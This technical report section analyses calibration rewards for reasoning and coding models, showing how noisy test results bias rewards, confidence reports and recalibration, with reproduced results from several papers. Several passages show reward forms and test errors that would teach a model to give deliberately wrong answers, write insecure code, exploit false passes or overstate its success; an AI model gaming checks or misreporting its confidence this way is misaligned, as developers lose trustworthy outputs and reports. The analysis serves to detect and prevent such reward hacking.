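### Rewarding correct answers and honest reports

The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lucky guess earns as much as a careful solution, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

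Y − (q − Y)².

With q = 0.80, a correct answer earns 0.96 and an incorrect one earns −0.64.

The first term, Y, is needed so that the model doesn't gain by giving wrong answers on purpose. If the reward were only −(q − Y)², an honest report would earn −p(1 − p) on average. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct would then earn −0.09, while a deliberately wrong answer with a report of 0 would earn 0. Adding Y raises the best expected reward to p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting the true probability that it is correct.

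Damani and colleagues prove that the same approach works with any bounded proper score, provided the reward for correctness is large enough. It fails with the log loss. With a correctness reward of 1, an honest report on an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer would again be better. The same is true whenever that chance is below about 65%.

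They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from HotpotQA to create uncertainty. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary correctness reward, and with a separate classifier trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers are correct.

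| Evaluation | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | With classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | With classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
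| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, although the classifier ranked the mathematics answers better than RLCR did. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before reporting its confidence only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

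Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions. The model trained on HotpotQA had an average calibration error of 0.21 on six other datasets, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the untrained model. When it answered the same question several times, its confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 1. On mathematics, a warm-up stage with written examples of uncertainty analysis reduced the calibration error to 0.08, but accuracy on other kinds of question fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

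These experiments mostly avoided the problem of noisy labels. Damani and colleagues found that errors in checking math answers could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost perfectly. Few programming tasks allow such a simple check. On HotpotQA, they counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference text, in both training and evaluation. A correct answer in different words would count as wrong, so the calibration error of 0.03 measures how well the model predicts an exact match.

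### Test results in the joint reward

The algebra in this part and the next two was derived for this report, except where the text credits another source. It applies the results of earlier sections to Damani and colleagues' reward.

Suppose a developer replaces Y with the test result T. Since T is 0 or 1, T² = T, so the reward becomes

T − (q − T)² = 2qT − q².

For a program that passes with probability t, the expected reward is

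2qt − q² = t² − (q − t)².

The expected reward reaches its maximum, t², when the model reports q = t. The model therefore learns to report the chance of passing and to favour the programs most likely to pass.

If every program has the same error rates and J is positive, the program most likely to pass is also the one most likely to be correct, so test errors distort the reports but not the choice of program. They also change how much the reward rises when a program improves. Raising the chance of being correct from 90% to 100% increases the best expected reward by 0.19 with true labels and by 0.14 with labels from the example suite (a = 0.20 and b = 0.05).

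When error rates vary between programs, training can favour an incorrect program over one that is more likely to be correct. In the opening example, the sorting function with the repeated-maximum bug has p = 0 but might have t = 0.70, which gives a best expected reward of 0.49. An alternative program with a 60% chance of being correct and the usual error rates has t = 0.65 and a best expected reward of 0.42. The model would therefore learn to write the function with the bug, even though it can recognise the bug, and to report a 70% chance of success.

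### Correcting the joint reward

With true labels, the reward simplifies to 2qY − q², which is a straight-line function of Y. Replacing Y with the corrected label U = (T − a)/J gives

2qU − q².

The mean of U is p, so the expected reward is

2qp − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model reports p, where it equals p², as with true labels. The reward equals U minus the backward-corrected Brier loss. With the example suite and a report of 0.80, the reward is 1.07 after a pass and −1.07 after a failure. Averaged over the test errors, it is 0.96 for a correct program and −0.64 for an incorrect one, the same as the original reward.

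Forward correction is less complete because it corrects only the report. The reward T − (a + Jq − T)² teaches the model to report p, the chance that its program is correct. But the best expected reward is t², where t is the chance of passing, so the choice of program still depends on t.

A developer might instead substitute U directly into the original formula, giving U − (q − U)². This is a different reward, because U² does not equal U. It subtracts the variance of U, which is a(1 − a)/J² for incorrect programs and b(1 − b)/J² for correct ones. The difference between these variances is (a − b)/J, so the best expected reward is

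p² + (a − b)p/J − a(1 − a)/J².

The best report is still p, and the last term is the same for every program. But the middle term changes how the reward depends on correctness. It adds a bonus for correctness if false passes are more common than false fails, and a penalty if false fails are more common.

The penalty matters for the human-written security tests that Wang and colleagues measured, where a = 1.7% and b = 16.7%. The table shows the best expected reward for programs with different chances of being secure.

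| Chance of being secure, p | True labels | Uncorrected tests | 2qU − q² | U − (q − U)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 | −0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | −0.033 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.069 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.181 | 0.25 | 0.133 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.565 | 0.81 | 0.619 |

Under the last reward, a certainly insecure program gets a higher expected reward than one with any nonzero chance of being secure below about 18%. On difficult tasks, this would teach the model to deliberately write insecure code and report 0.

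The reward 2qU − q² avoids this problem but has the same drawbacks as the backward-corrected loss. Dividing by J makes the reward noisier and, when error rates vary, can make exploiting a predictable test error slightly more rewarding.

### What group normalisation cancels

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each task, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

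Cai and colleagues warn that this normalisation cancels the correction of a pass/fail reward. Suppose five of eight programs pass. The average of T is 0.625 and its standard deviation is 0.484, so each passing program has an advantage of 0.77 and each failing one −1.29. With the example suite, the average of U is 0.567 and its standard deviation is 0.645, which gives the same advantages. In general, the correction subtracts a constant from T and divides the result by J to get U, and normalisation undoes both steps.

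The corrected confidence reward is also a straight-line function of T if every program in the group has the same report. When the reports vary, multiplying it by J shows what the correction adds:

J(2qU − q²) = (2qT − q²) + (a + b)q² − 2aq.

The last two terms depend on q, so subtracting the group average does not remove them. For example, suppose 20% of programs that are certainly incorrect pass the tests. Without correction, reporting 0.20 earns an average reward of 0.04 and reporting 0 earns 0, so training favours 0.20. Correction lowers the average reward for reporting 0.20 to −0.04, so training favours 0.

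Dividing by the standard deviation can still cancel some or all of the correction. In a group of two programs with different rewards, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so they depend only on which reward is higher. The correction has no effect in such a group, even when the reports differ, because it cannot change this order. With or without it, a pass earns at least zero and a failure at most zero, and a higher report raises the reward for a pass and lowers it for a failure. In larger groups, the division still makes each reward's weight depend on the other test results.

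A developer should therefore subtract the average but not divide by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues prove that, if the answers in a group are independent, subtracting the average only scales the expected update by 1 − 1/K, where K is the group size. In their own corrections, they replace the standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing number. Damani and colleagues had already dropped the division from RLCR because they thought this might help the model learn from severe miscalibration. They used groups of 32 answers, for which 1 − 1/K is about 0.97, so RLCR's normalisation would need no further change for the corrected reward.

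### Correcting rewards for task accuracy

Cai and colleagues tested corrections for training without confidence reports, where the only aim is to solve more problems. Their backward correction replaces T with U. Their forward correction multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by b after a pass and by b − 1 after a failure. With b = 0.05, these weights are 0.05 and −0.95. The weights average to zero for correct answers and to −J for incorrect ones, whatever the false-pass rate. On average, the update moves the model away from incorrect answers, in the same direction as training on true labels.

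This correction requires only b, but when the error rates are constant, uncorrected test results also produce updates in the right direction on average. The forward weight is T minus the constant 1 − b, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the constant matters in practice because batches are small and GRPO limits the size of each step. The algorithm also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. For a confidence report, by contrast, the correction changes the value the model should learn.

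They estimate b during training by sending a random 10% of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that checks answers. The number TinyV accepts, divided by 0.10, estimates how many correct answers the main checker rejected. They then estimate b by dividing this result by the sum of the result and the number of answers that passed the main checker. They average the estimates of b over successive training steps to follow changes in the model.

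The calculation assumes that every passing answer is correct. This is reasonable for the paper's rule-based mathematics checker, which wrongly rejected 52 answers on 500 problems and wrongly accepted none. It is less reasonable for code test suites, which can pass incorrect programs. In the running example, 30 false fails and 650 passes give an estimate of 4.4%, close to the true 5%. But if only 100 of the 1,000 programs are correct, five false fails and 275 passes give an estimate of 1.8%, although the true rate is still 5%. Incorrect answers that the second checker accepts inflate the estimate, as they do with human reviewers.

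In experiments with artificial errors (a = 0.10 and b = 0.20), both corrections did better than uncorrected training and nearly as well as training with exact rewards. Cai and colleagues also tested the corrections with wrong error rates. Backward correction did worse when the assumed rates were too high, because it then divides by a smaller J. Forward correction was much less sensitive to a wrong value of b.

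A harder test used a = 0.20 throughout, but b was 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an average accuracy of 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. Uncorrected training lowered this to 17.6%, while training with backward correction raised it to 31.2% and training with forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The correction is probably not the only cause of this large gap, because the corrected runs also skipped the division by the group's standard deviation.

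The next table shows average accuracy on the same benchmarks after training with real checkers. In the "second opinions" runs, TinyV could overturn some of the rule-based checker's rejections. The runs in the last column also used the estimate of b and the forward correction.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Second opinions | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
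| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Forward correction improved on the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When the model had eight attempts at each problem, the share of problems solved at least once rose for two models but fell slightly for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (from 42.6% to 42.4%) and Llama (from 27.7% to 26.8%).

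Errors in the reward can also damage unrelated abilities. Training Llama on rewards with uncorrected artificial errors lowered its accuracy on a set of school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, accuracy stayed at about 74%.

### Learning speed and the sign of J

Rad and colleagues explain mathematically why a model can learn from inaccurate tests. Let m be the share of a model's programs for a task that are incorrect. In their simplified account of GRPO, this share changes at the rate

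−ηJm²(1 − m)²/σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the test results. All the other quantities are positive for m between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, the share of incorrect programs falls towards zero. If J is zero, training has no consistent effect, and if J is negative, incorrect programs take over.

In this theory, positive values of J lead to the same final accuracy, but a smaller J makes learning slower. False fails also slow the last stage. When b = 0, nearly every program eventually passes, so σ shrinks and dividing by it amplifies the few remaining failures. The share of incorrect programs then falls as 1/n², where n is the number of training steps. When b is above zero, false fails keep σ from shrinking, and the share falls only as 1/n. Late in training, cutting the share tenfold then takes ten times as many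 steps instead of about three times as many.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs, with errors deliberately added to the rewards. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training runs have a limited number of steps, and these runs did not all reach the same accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes.

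The theory also assumes that the model sometimes writes a correct program. If it never does, there is nothing for the reward to reinforce.

Longer training does not remove the bias from confidence reports, because the reward 2qT − q² still trains the model to report the chance of passing the test. A positive J is enough for the model to improve its programs, but unbiased confidence reports require the corrected reward.

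### Evidence from 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark although the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, and J alone cannot explain the difference. Exploitable errors were more damaging. In one study of training against a language-model judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers.

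The review also gives reasons to doubt that corrections based on average rates would work for code. In one study, researchers made wrong labels from a model's own mistaken answers, and forward correction failed even with the true error rates. These errors depended on the question, as errors from weak tests often do. No study in the review tested either correction against false passes that the model could learn to trigger.

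Errors can also be correlated within a group. One study of rule-based checkers found a correlation of 0.53 between their failures on eight answers to the same question, although Gupta and Joshi note that the question's difficulty may explain part of the correlation. Correlated errors are also likely for code, because the same test suite normally checks every program in a group.

Most of the evidence comes from a few models and from mathematics. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. This is a concern because random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems. Three of the four models in Cai and colleagues' comparison are based on Qwen, and the Llama model gained the least from forward correction.

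### Error rates that change during training

A correction can become outdated because training changes the programs being tested. Suppose 80 of the 400 incorrect programs in the running example have bugs that the tests always miss, and the other 320 have bugs that they always catch. If training turns 240 of those 320 into correct programs, 160 incorrect programs remain, of which 80 pass. The false-pass rate rises from 20% to 50%, even though the tests are the same and the model has not learned to exploit them.

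If the developer still uses a = 0.20, the correction is too weak. A model that knows a program is incorrect, but not whether the tests will catch the bug, will learn to report (0.50 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.40 instead of 0. The estimated share of correct programs will be about 90%, although the true share is 84%.

The review includes evidence of such changes, but little of it concerns tests. The checker mentioned earlier, which accepted more wrong answers from stronger models, was not used in reinforcement learning. In a study that did train a model, a weak language-model judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share marked wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

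Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that checkers with a reference answer or test suite also become less accurate. Zhang's study of MBPP is evidence against this in one setting, since the share of rewards going to apparent false passes did not grow over 800 steps. But the false-pass rate, the share of incorrect programs that pass the tests, could still have risen if the number of incorrect programs that failed the tests fell while the number of false passes stayed the same.

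Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. A corrected confidence reward would probably need more frequent checks, because it uses the rates at every step. Cai and colleagues' method can track b, but a developer must also review a sample of passing programs to track a.

Cai and colleagues and Rad and colleagues measured how many tasks the models solved, but not whether the models' stated confidence was calibrated. Damani and colleagues measured calibration, but did not correct for checker errors or train on code. None of these three papers tests a noise-corrected confidence reward on code. Gupta and Joshi list ten types of remedy, none of which corrects a reward for stated confidence. The case for 2qU − q² therefore rests on algebra that assumes the error rates are known and constant.

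## Measuring and repairing calibration with noisy test results

A developer can also leave the model as it is and adjust its reports after training. This suits commercial coding models, whose weights most developers cannot change. Measuring and repairing miscalibration both require labels, and using test results as labels biases both steps.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps between reports and success rates across bins of programs with similar reports:

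ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |success rate in bin k − average report in bin k|,

where nₖ is the number of programs in bin k and n is the total.

Suppose a predictor gives three different reports to 1,000 programs, and the example suite (a = 0.20, b = 0.05) tests them.

| Report | Programs | Pass | Correct | Gap to pass rate | Gap to correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 300 | 105 (35%) | 60 (20%) | 0 | 0.15 |
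| 0.65 | 300 | 195 (65%) | 180 (60%) | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.875 | 400 | 350 (87.5%) | 360 (90%) | 0 | 0.025 |

The ECE is zero when measured against test results, but against correctness it is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. A second predictor that reports 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90 for the same groups has an ECE of 0.07 against test results and zero against correctness. A developer who compares their ECEs against test results will choose the first predictor, even though the second is better calibrated to correctness.

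Replacing T with the corrected label U = (T − a)/J fixes this. In the first bin, each of the 105 passes counts as 1.067 and each of the 195 failures as −0.267, so the total is 60 and the average is 0.20. The averages in the other bins are 0.60 and 0.90, so the first predictor's ECE is now 0.07 and the second's is zero.

The ECE has weaknesses even with true labels. Like any measure of calibration alone, it does not penalise an uninformative predictor, so Spiess and colleagues also report a skill score. Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel within a bin. Hanada and Futami give the example of a predictor that reports 0.25 for half the cases and 0.75 for the rest, when the true frequency is 0.50 for both. The true calibration error is 0.25, but the ECE is zero if a single bin contains all the cases.

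### The noise-corrected estimate and its errors

Hanada and Futami estimate a finished predictor's ECE from the average of U in each bin. If each case has several noisy labels, they take a weighted average of the corrected labels. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variance that label errors add to each U. If 60% of programs are correct and a developer adds a second suite with a = b = 0.10 to the example suite, the example suite gets 46% of the weight and the second suite gets 54%. If the second suite is instead the thin one with a = 0.90 and b = 0.05, it gets less than 1%. These weights are optimal only if the suites' errors are independent given correctness, but any fixed weights that add up to one leave the average of U correct.

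They also prove a limit on how far the estimate can be from the true ECE. The limit has three terms, shown here for a single test suite, where M is the number of bins and n is the number of programs. The last column uses the example suite, 1,000 programs, ten equal bins and a 95% confidence level.

| Source of error | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Bin width × the fastest change in miscalibration per unit of report | 0.03 |
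| Sampling | (1/J) × √(2(M ln 2 + ln 40)/n) | 0.19 |
| Wrong error rates | The larger of the errors in a and b, divided by the estimated J | 0.05 if a is wrong by 0.04 |

The binning figure is for a predictor calibrated to test results. Its miscalibration changes by 1/J − 1, or a third of a point, for every one-point change in the report. The sampling figure is a worst case, and typical errors are much smaller.

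More test results reduce the sampling error and allow narrower bins, which reduce the binning error. With the best bin width, the limit on these two errors is inversely proportional to the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many programs. Extra test results do not correct wrong values of a and b unless the developer also uses them to improve those estimates. The limit cannot serve as a confidence interval, because it depends on the true rates.

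Sampling error also makes a well-calibrated predictor look worse than it is, because ECE averages absolute gaps, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor reports 0.60 for 100 programs. The average absolute gap between 0.60 and the mean label is about 0.04 with true labels, 0.05 with corrected labels from the example suite and 0.41 with corrected labels from the thin suite. A large corrected ECE on a poor test suite may therefore be mostly noise.

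In a simulation with 8,000 cases and three annotators, Hanada and Futami estimated the ECE of a perfectly calibrated predictor. The estimate was off by 2.0 points on average when they used half the cases to estimate the error rates and half to measure calibration, and by 1.3 points when they used all the cases for both. In another condition, a simple majority vote did about as well as the correction, since independent annotators with error rates of 6% to 18% rarely make the same mistake. A majority vote would help less with test suites that tend to miss the same bugs.

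### Three ways to adjust reports

Recalibration uses a function fitted to labelled cases to convert each report into a new one. Two common functions adjust the log-odds of the report, z = ln(q/(1 − q)), and turn the result back into a probability with the logistic function σ.

| Method | New report | What the developer fits |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/τ) | One number, the temperature τ |
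| Platt scaling | σ(uz + v) | A slope u and a shift v |
| Histogram binning | The average label in the report's bin | One number per bin |

With test results as labels, all three methods estimate the chance of passing. Hanada and Futami instead estimate the chance of being correct. They fit temperature and Platt scaling with the corrected log loss. Because this loss has no lower bound, they restrict the fitted parameters to keep reports away from 0 and 1. For histogram binning, they average U in each bin and clip the average to the range from 0 to 1. Unlike clipping each U, this cannot move the average further from the true share, which must lie in that range.

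Histogram binning has the stronger guarantee, a limit on the ECE after recalibration, but it gives every program in a bin the same report. For the other two methods, Hanada and Futami prove only that the log loss on true labels comes close to the lowest that the function allows, which does not guarantee a lower ECE.

Temperature scaling is poorly suited to correcting for test errors. It moves reports on either side of 0.5 in opposite directions and leaves 0.5 unchanged. In the first table, the report of 0.35 needs to fall to 0.20 and the report of 0.65 to 0.60, so no temperature can correct both. Platt scaling can lower both because it includes a shift.

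A second simulation by Hanada and Futami shows this limitation. The predictor's reports needed to be both stretched and shifted, and its ECE was 11.4%. Corrected temperature scaling reduced this only to 6.6%, and temperature scaling with true labels did no better. Corrected Platt scaling reached 1.0%, close to the 0.6% achieved with true labels. Without correction, temperature scaling left the ECE at 11.5% and Platt scaling at 9.3%.

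### Experiments with simulated and human label errors

Hanada and Futami then tested recalibration on four sets of tabular data, including records of income and credit-card defaults. They trained six kinds of predictor on the original labels and simulated two to four error-prone annotators for the recalibration data. The methods had to estimate the annotators' error rates from the noisy labels. The table gives the average ECE, in per cent, on the original labels of separate test cases. "Raw" means recalibration fitted to the averaged noisy labels.

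| Data | Before | Temperature, raw | Temperature, corrected | Platt, raw | Platt, corrected | Histogram, raw | Histogram, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 3.4 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Recalibrating on raw noisy labels increased the ECE in eleven of the twelve comparisons and barely changed it in the other. Corrected Platt scaling and histogram binning reduced it on all four datasets, but corrected temperature scaling increased it on MEPS from 10.7% to 12.1%. The simulated annotators made independent errors at constant rates, as the method assumes.

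The errors in the other experiment came from human labellers. CIFAR-10N contains 50,000 small photographs, each labelled by three people. Hanada and Futami reduced the task to distinguishing animals from vehicles and took the probabilities from CLIP, a general image model. They estimated the error rates from the human labels alone, using Dawid and Skene's model, and kept the dataset's original labels as a reference. The table again gives the ECE in per cent.

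| Recalibration | Against averaged human labels | Against reference labels | Noise-corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Temperature, raw | 2.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Platt, raw | 2.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Histogram, raw | 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Temperature, corrected | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Platt, corrected | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Histogram, corrected | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three raw fits brought the predictions closer to the human labels but at least doubled the ECE against the reference labels. The corrected fits moved the predictions further from the human labels but lowered the ECE against the reference labels. Someone who compared the predictions directly with the human labels would therefore have preferred the raw fits. The noise-corrected estimate, computed from those same labels, correctly showed whether each fit raised or lowered the ECE against the reference labels.

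This is encouraging because nothing guaranteed that errors would be constant or independent, and an earlier study found that mistakes in this dataset depend on the image. However, the result covers only one fairly easy task. Errors made by people labelling photographs separately are also probably more independent than errors in test suites written from the same task description.

### Methods with simpler assumptions

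*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025), a thesis focused on medical imaging, develops Noisy Temperature Scaling. The method uses noisy labels and an estimate of the noise to infer how well a model is calibrated to clean labels, then chooses the temperature accordingly. One version accepts a full noise matrix, and a simpler one assumes uniform noise, described by a single number. Penso reports that label noise seems to disrupt calibration more than training.

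For a pass/fail label, uniform noise means that a and b are equal. Suppose a developer assumes this for the example suite and sets both rates to 0.125. J is still correct at 0.75, but the estimated shares of correct programs in the three bins of the first table are 30%, 70% and 100%, each 10 points too high. The simpler version is therefore unsuitable for a test suite whose false passes are much more common than its false fails.

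*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to labels that contradict the predictor and does not estimate error rates. Its method, LWCal, computes the log loss of each report on its noisy label and compares it with the median loss. The label's weight is 0.5 at the median loss and falls to as little as 0.05 as the loss rises. LWCal then fits isotonic regression, a step function that never decreases as the report rises, to the weighted labels.

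The LWCal experiments used random forests as the predictors on nine small tabular datasets. The table shows the average ECE on clean test labels, in per cent.

| Labels flipped | Before | Ordinary isotonic regression | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 19.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 21.2 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| 40% | 18.5 | 16.6 | 19.8 |

LWCal worked well up to 30% noise but made predictions worse at 40%. When positive labels were flipped more often than negative ones, its ECE was 14.6%, no better than the 14.4% of ordinary isotonic regression, and recalibration raised the log loss from 0.428 to 0.450. A second version moves predictions back towards the original reports when more than 29% of the labels contradict the predictor, which reduced the log loss under uneven noise to 0.410.

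LWCal assumes that when the predictor and a label disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. This is a bad assumption for an overconfident coding model. Suppose a model reports 0.90 for every program and 22% of them pass. LWCal's formula gives each pass a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0.5, so the recalibrated prediction is 0.36. Ordinary recalibration would give 0.22, and even that could be too high if some of the passes were false. LWCal also gives full weight to a false pass that the model predicted, because the label agrees with the prediction.

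### Choosing a method for code

The simplest option is to convert each report with (q − a)/J. This suits a predictor that was trained on test results and is still calibrated to them on the current tasks. The developer should check that calibration first, because dividing by J turns a 3-point error in the chance of passing into a 4-point error in the chance of being correct.

Fitting a function to corrected labels is better when the reports are not calibrated to test results, for example when a model states its confidence in words. It requires many test results and good estimates of a and b. For histogram binning, fitting to corrected labels gives the same answer as fitting to test results and then applying (q − a)/J, because the average U in a bin is the bin's pass rate with that formula applied. For Platt scaling, the two methods can give different answers. Fitting the curve to corrected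 labels is usually better, because the logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, but the chance of passing in the running example runs only from 0.20 to 0.95.

Both options fail if the predictor can anticipate the tests' mistakes. A developer can avoid this problem by having reviewers judge a random sample of programs and fitting the function to their verdicts. This requires neither a nor b, but reviewers can judge only a limited number of programs.

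Suppose a developer can get 300 random reviews of programs like those in the first table and has enough test results to know each bin's pass rate almost exactly. The developer could use the reviews in three ways. The first is to estimate the share of correct programs in each bin from the verdicts alone. The second is to start from the bin's pass rate, subtract the share of false passes found in review and add the share of false fails. The third is to use all 300 verdicts to estimate a single a and b. The table gives the standard error of each approach in percentage points.

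| Report | Truly correct | Verdicts alone | Pass rate adjusted by reviews | Single a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 20% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.65 | 60% | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.875 | 90% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Using a single a and b gives the most precise estimates if the rates are constant, but it improves on adjusting each bin's pass rate by at most 1.2 points. In the earlier two-group example, assuming constant rates made the estimated correct share wrong by 11 points in each group. Adjusting the pass rate within each bin does not require constant rates, so it is usually the safer choice for code.

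A predictor can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for particular kinds of task. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) addresses this with multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of several groups. The study groups programs by complexity, length and programming language, and labels them using unit tests. Multicalibration raised the Brier skill score by up to 0.37 over ordinary recalibration.

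With noisy tests, however, calibrating within groups can make predictions less accurate. In the two-group example, 60% of the programs in each group are correct, but 57% pass the thorough tests and 73% pass the thin ones. A predictor that gives every program the overall pass rate of 65% is 5 points too high in both groups. A predictor calibrated to each group's test results gives 57% and 73%, which are off by 3 and 13 points, or 8 on average. With multicalibration, a difference between tests would therefore appear as a difference between programs, unless the developer corrects each group's results using that group's own error rates.

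### Overconfidence measured against tests

Published measurements of coding models' calibration mostly treat passing the tests as being correct. Whether their conclusions hold despite test errors depends on the size of the gap between the average reported probability of success, m, and the pass rate, r. If m is above r and no incorrect solutions pass, the average report would be right if the share of correct solutions that fail, b, were 1 − r/m. If m is below r and no correct solutions fail, it would be right if the share of incorrect solutions that pass, a, were (r − m)/(1 − m).

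*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* compared stated confidence with test results on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 107 lines of code. Separate agents built on the same model reviewed each finished patch or judged the work partway through.

| Model and time of estimate | Average estimate | Pass rate | Error rate that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
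| Gemini 3 Pro, finished patch | 77% | 22% | b = 71% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, finished patch | 73% | 35% | b = 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, finished patch | 61% | 27% | b = 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, halfway | 37% | 27% | b = 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, three-quarters through | 17% | 27% | a = 12% |

Test errors cannot plausibly explain the gap for the finished patches. Gemini's estimates would be right on average only if the tests rejected 71% of correct patches, and any false passes would push that figure higher. The highest overall false-fail rate in the audits described earlier was 16.7%, for human-written security tests. At that rate, and with no false passes, 26% of Gemini's patches would be correct, which is 51 percentage points below its average estimate.

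The result in the last row is much less certain. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude appears underconfident by 10 points, but a false-pass rate of 12% would remove the gap. At a = 20% and b = 0, only 9% of the patches would be correct, and Claude would be overconfident by 8 points. Such rates are plausible for this kind of task, since the estimates for SWE-bench Verified were 30–36%. Those exact estimates cannot apply here, because a cannot exceed the 27% pass rate if J is positive. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since the margin of error for a 27% pass rate on 100 tasks is about 9 points.

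Claude's estimates would not necessarily be calibrated even if the averages matched. Its confidence fell during 97% of the tasks, and it fell slightly more on tasks that later passed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

Test errors also complicate comparisons between methods. Asking the reviewing agents to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But if a reviewer finds a real bug that the tests miss, its low estimate counts as an error. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, but this was also measured against test results. If a were 10% and b were zero, the 35% pass rate would mean that 28% of patches were correct, and the rescaled estimates would be about 7 percentage points too high on average.

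Token probabilities give a less extreme example. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, OpenCoder's average token confidence on MBPP+ was 92%, while 71% of its programs passed. Zhang's audit of the extra tests in MBPP+ suggests a false-fail rate of up to about 10%, assuming that every program not confirmed as wrong was correct. At that rate, and with no false passes, 79% of OpenCoder's programs would be correct. The model would still be overconfident, by 13 points instead of 21.

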